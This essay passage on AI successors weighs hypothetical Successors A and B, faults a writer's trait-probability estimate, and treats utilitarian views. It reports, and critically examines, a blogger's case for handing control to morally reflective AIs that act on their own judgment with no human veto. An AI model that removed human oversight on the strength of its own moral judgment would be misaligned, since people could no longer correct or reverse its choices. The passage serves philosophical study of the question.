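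The critic objects that maximising any single quantity gives absurd results. For example, by the shortest-program measure of complexity that Armstrong and Mindermann used, a play is less complex than a random string of the same length, because its letters and phrases recur. A successor that maximised this kind of complexity would replace the books in the library with random letters. A sympathetic reader of Faggella answers that potentia means life growing more complex while respecting individuals, which is not a quantity of this kind. But respect for individuals is a human value, which Successor B has and Successor A may lack.

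People can also use lists of traits to make calculations. One writer on AI risk has estimated how likely future AIs are to have each of six traits that would make them valuable successors.

| Trait | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| They are conscious | 0.80 |
| There is more than one of them | 0.90 |
| They care about one another | 0.99 |
| They get bored | 0.90 |
| They don't tamper with their own reward signals | 0.80 |
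| They keep seeking out new things to learn | 0.90 |

Multiplying the probabilities for the six traits gives 0.46. The writer lowers this to about a third because the list is incomplete. The writer gave a seventh trait, the feeling of having a will of one's own, a probability of 0.5 but left it out as inessential. Including it would have reduced the product to 0.23.

Multiplying the estimates is correct only if the traits are independent, as a commenter noted, and they may not be. For instance, curious minds may be more easily bored. Even if each of the six estimates is right, the chance of getting all six traits could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.80. It would be 0.80 if any AI that had one of the two least likely traits also had all the others. It would be 0.29 if no AI lacked more than one trait, because the chance of lacking at least one would then be the sum of the six separate chances,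 0.71.

The writer also estimated the risk of a future in which nothing of value survives. Multiplying the chances that each of the six traits would be missing gave about 4 in 10 million. But this counts a future as worthless only if it lacks all six. If losing any one of them is enough, as Yudkowsky fears, the risk is 54% on the same estimates. Even if a worthless future must lack all six, the risk could be as high as 1%, or 25,000 times the writer's figure, if the traits tended to be missing together.

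Another commenter observed that an AI could have all six traits and still want only paperclips. Successor A is close to this. It is conscious, can get bored, and has colleagues. If its engineers care about one another and leave their own rewards alone, it could have every trait on the list and still open the gates. Successor B could also have every trait. The two differ most in their concern for anyone outside their own civilisation, which the list leaves out.

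### The good of everyone, whoever they are

Many utilitarians hold the total view, on which the best future is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, no matter who has it. If conscious AIs want regular curves and get them, their satisfaction counts as much as that of people who want libraries and get them. One utilitarian therefore argues that giving AIs human preferences has no clear value in itself, because AIs are likely to satisfy whatever preferences they have. He sees no reason to rank a person's wish for a luxury watch above an AI's wish for a paperclip.

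Shared preferences could still matter indirectly, if minds with human values were more likely to fill the universe with happy beings. He doubts that they would be, because few people want to do this, and people who bring conscious creatures into existence usually do so for some other purpose, such as food. Many people also prefer to leave wild places alone, even if large numbers of happy minds could live there.

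This reasoning could favour Successor A. Suppose Successor B sets aside a tenth of the valley for the graves, the library and the dogs, and has 900,000 members, while Successor A uses the whole valley and has 1,000,000. If each life is worth 1, Successor A's future is worth 1,000,000 and Successor B's is worth 900,000 plus the value of the dogs' lives. A few hundred dogs would not close the gap, even if their suffering in the flood is counted too. If Successor A had the smaller population, the reasoning would favour Successor B. In both cases, the fact that one of them shares our values does not matter for its own sake.

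But a successor's preferences also affect how it treats others. Successor A might flood another intelligent species and kill far more beings than its extra members could make up for. Over a long enough future, concern for strangers could matter more than any difference in population. Utilitarians can accept this, which would give them a practical reason to prefer Successor B. They might add that humans, who share Successor B's values, have often treated other animals badly.

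In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) would let the successor choose its own goals. This is the Forethought essay that suggested dividing space between present human values and AIs that pursue the good. It argues that AIs could make better decisions than people because they could be cleverer, faster, and more virtuous, since their designers can aim for virtue, unlike the natural selection that shaped people.

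The case for letting AIs work out what is right depends on how much worse a moral mistake could make the world. Suppose someone could create 100 billion lives, each with a wellbeing of 0.1. On the total view, they would add 10 billion to the value of the world. On a critical-level theory, a new life is good only if its wellbeing is above a certain level. If that level is 0.2, each life counts as minus 0.1, and the same population makes the world worse by 10 billion. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a reasonable compromise between moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best world, and that a world not guided by any moral theory, much like the present one, would have less than a tenth of that, or under 1 per cent of the best. If there are no moral truths to find, the AIs should act like a parliament, with seats for each theory in proportion to the number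 of people who would accept it after reflection.

Neither successor quite fits this plan. Successor A would fit only if moral argument could persuade it to give up its curves when they burden others too much. Successor B comes closer, because it reflects and cares about others, but the blogger is very worried about AIs that lock in the moral beliefs of present-day humans. Suppose Successor B came across a good argument that the stone around the cemetery should have gone to housing its young. It would ask whether people would still want it to keep its promise after reflection, while the blogger's ideal AI would ask only whether keeping the promise was right. The two questions have the same answer if enough human reflection leads to the moral truth. If it doesn't, the blogger would want the AI to follow the truth.

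People would first have to find out whether an AI was good at moral philosophy. The blogger suggests asking professional philosophers whether it reasons better than the best humans. The blogger doesn't think humans should keep a veto after that, since a beginner with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would not improve his play. But Carlsen proves his skill by winning games, and nothing comparable would prove that a mind was right about the graves. Philosophers who disagree with one another could judge only whether its arguments seemed good. The blogger also recommends making an early handover reversible, through some legal process for humans to take power back. The last residents could not rely on that process, because soon no humans would be left to use it.
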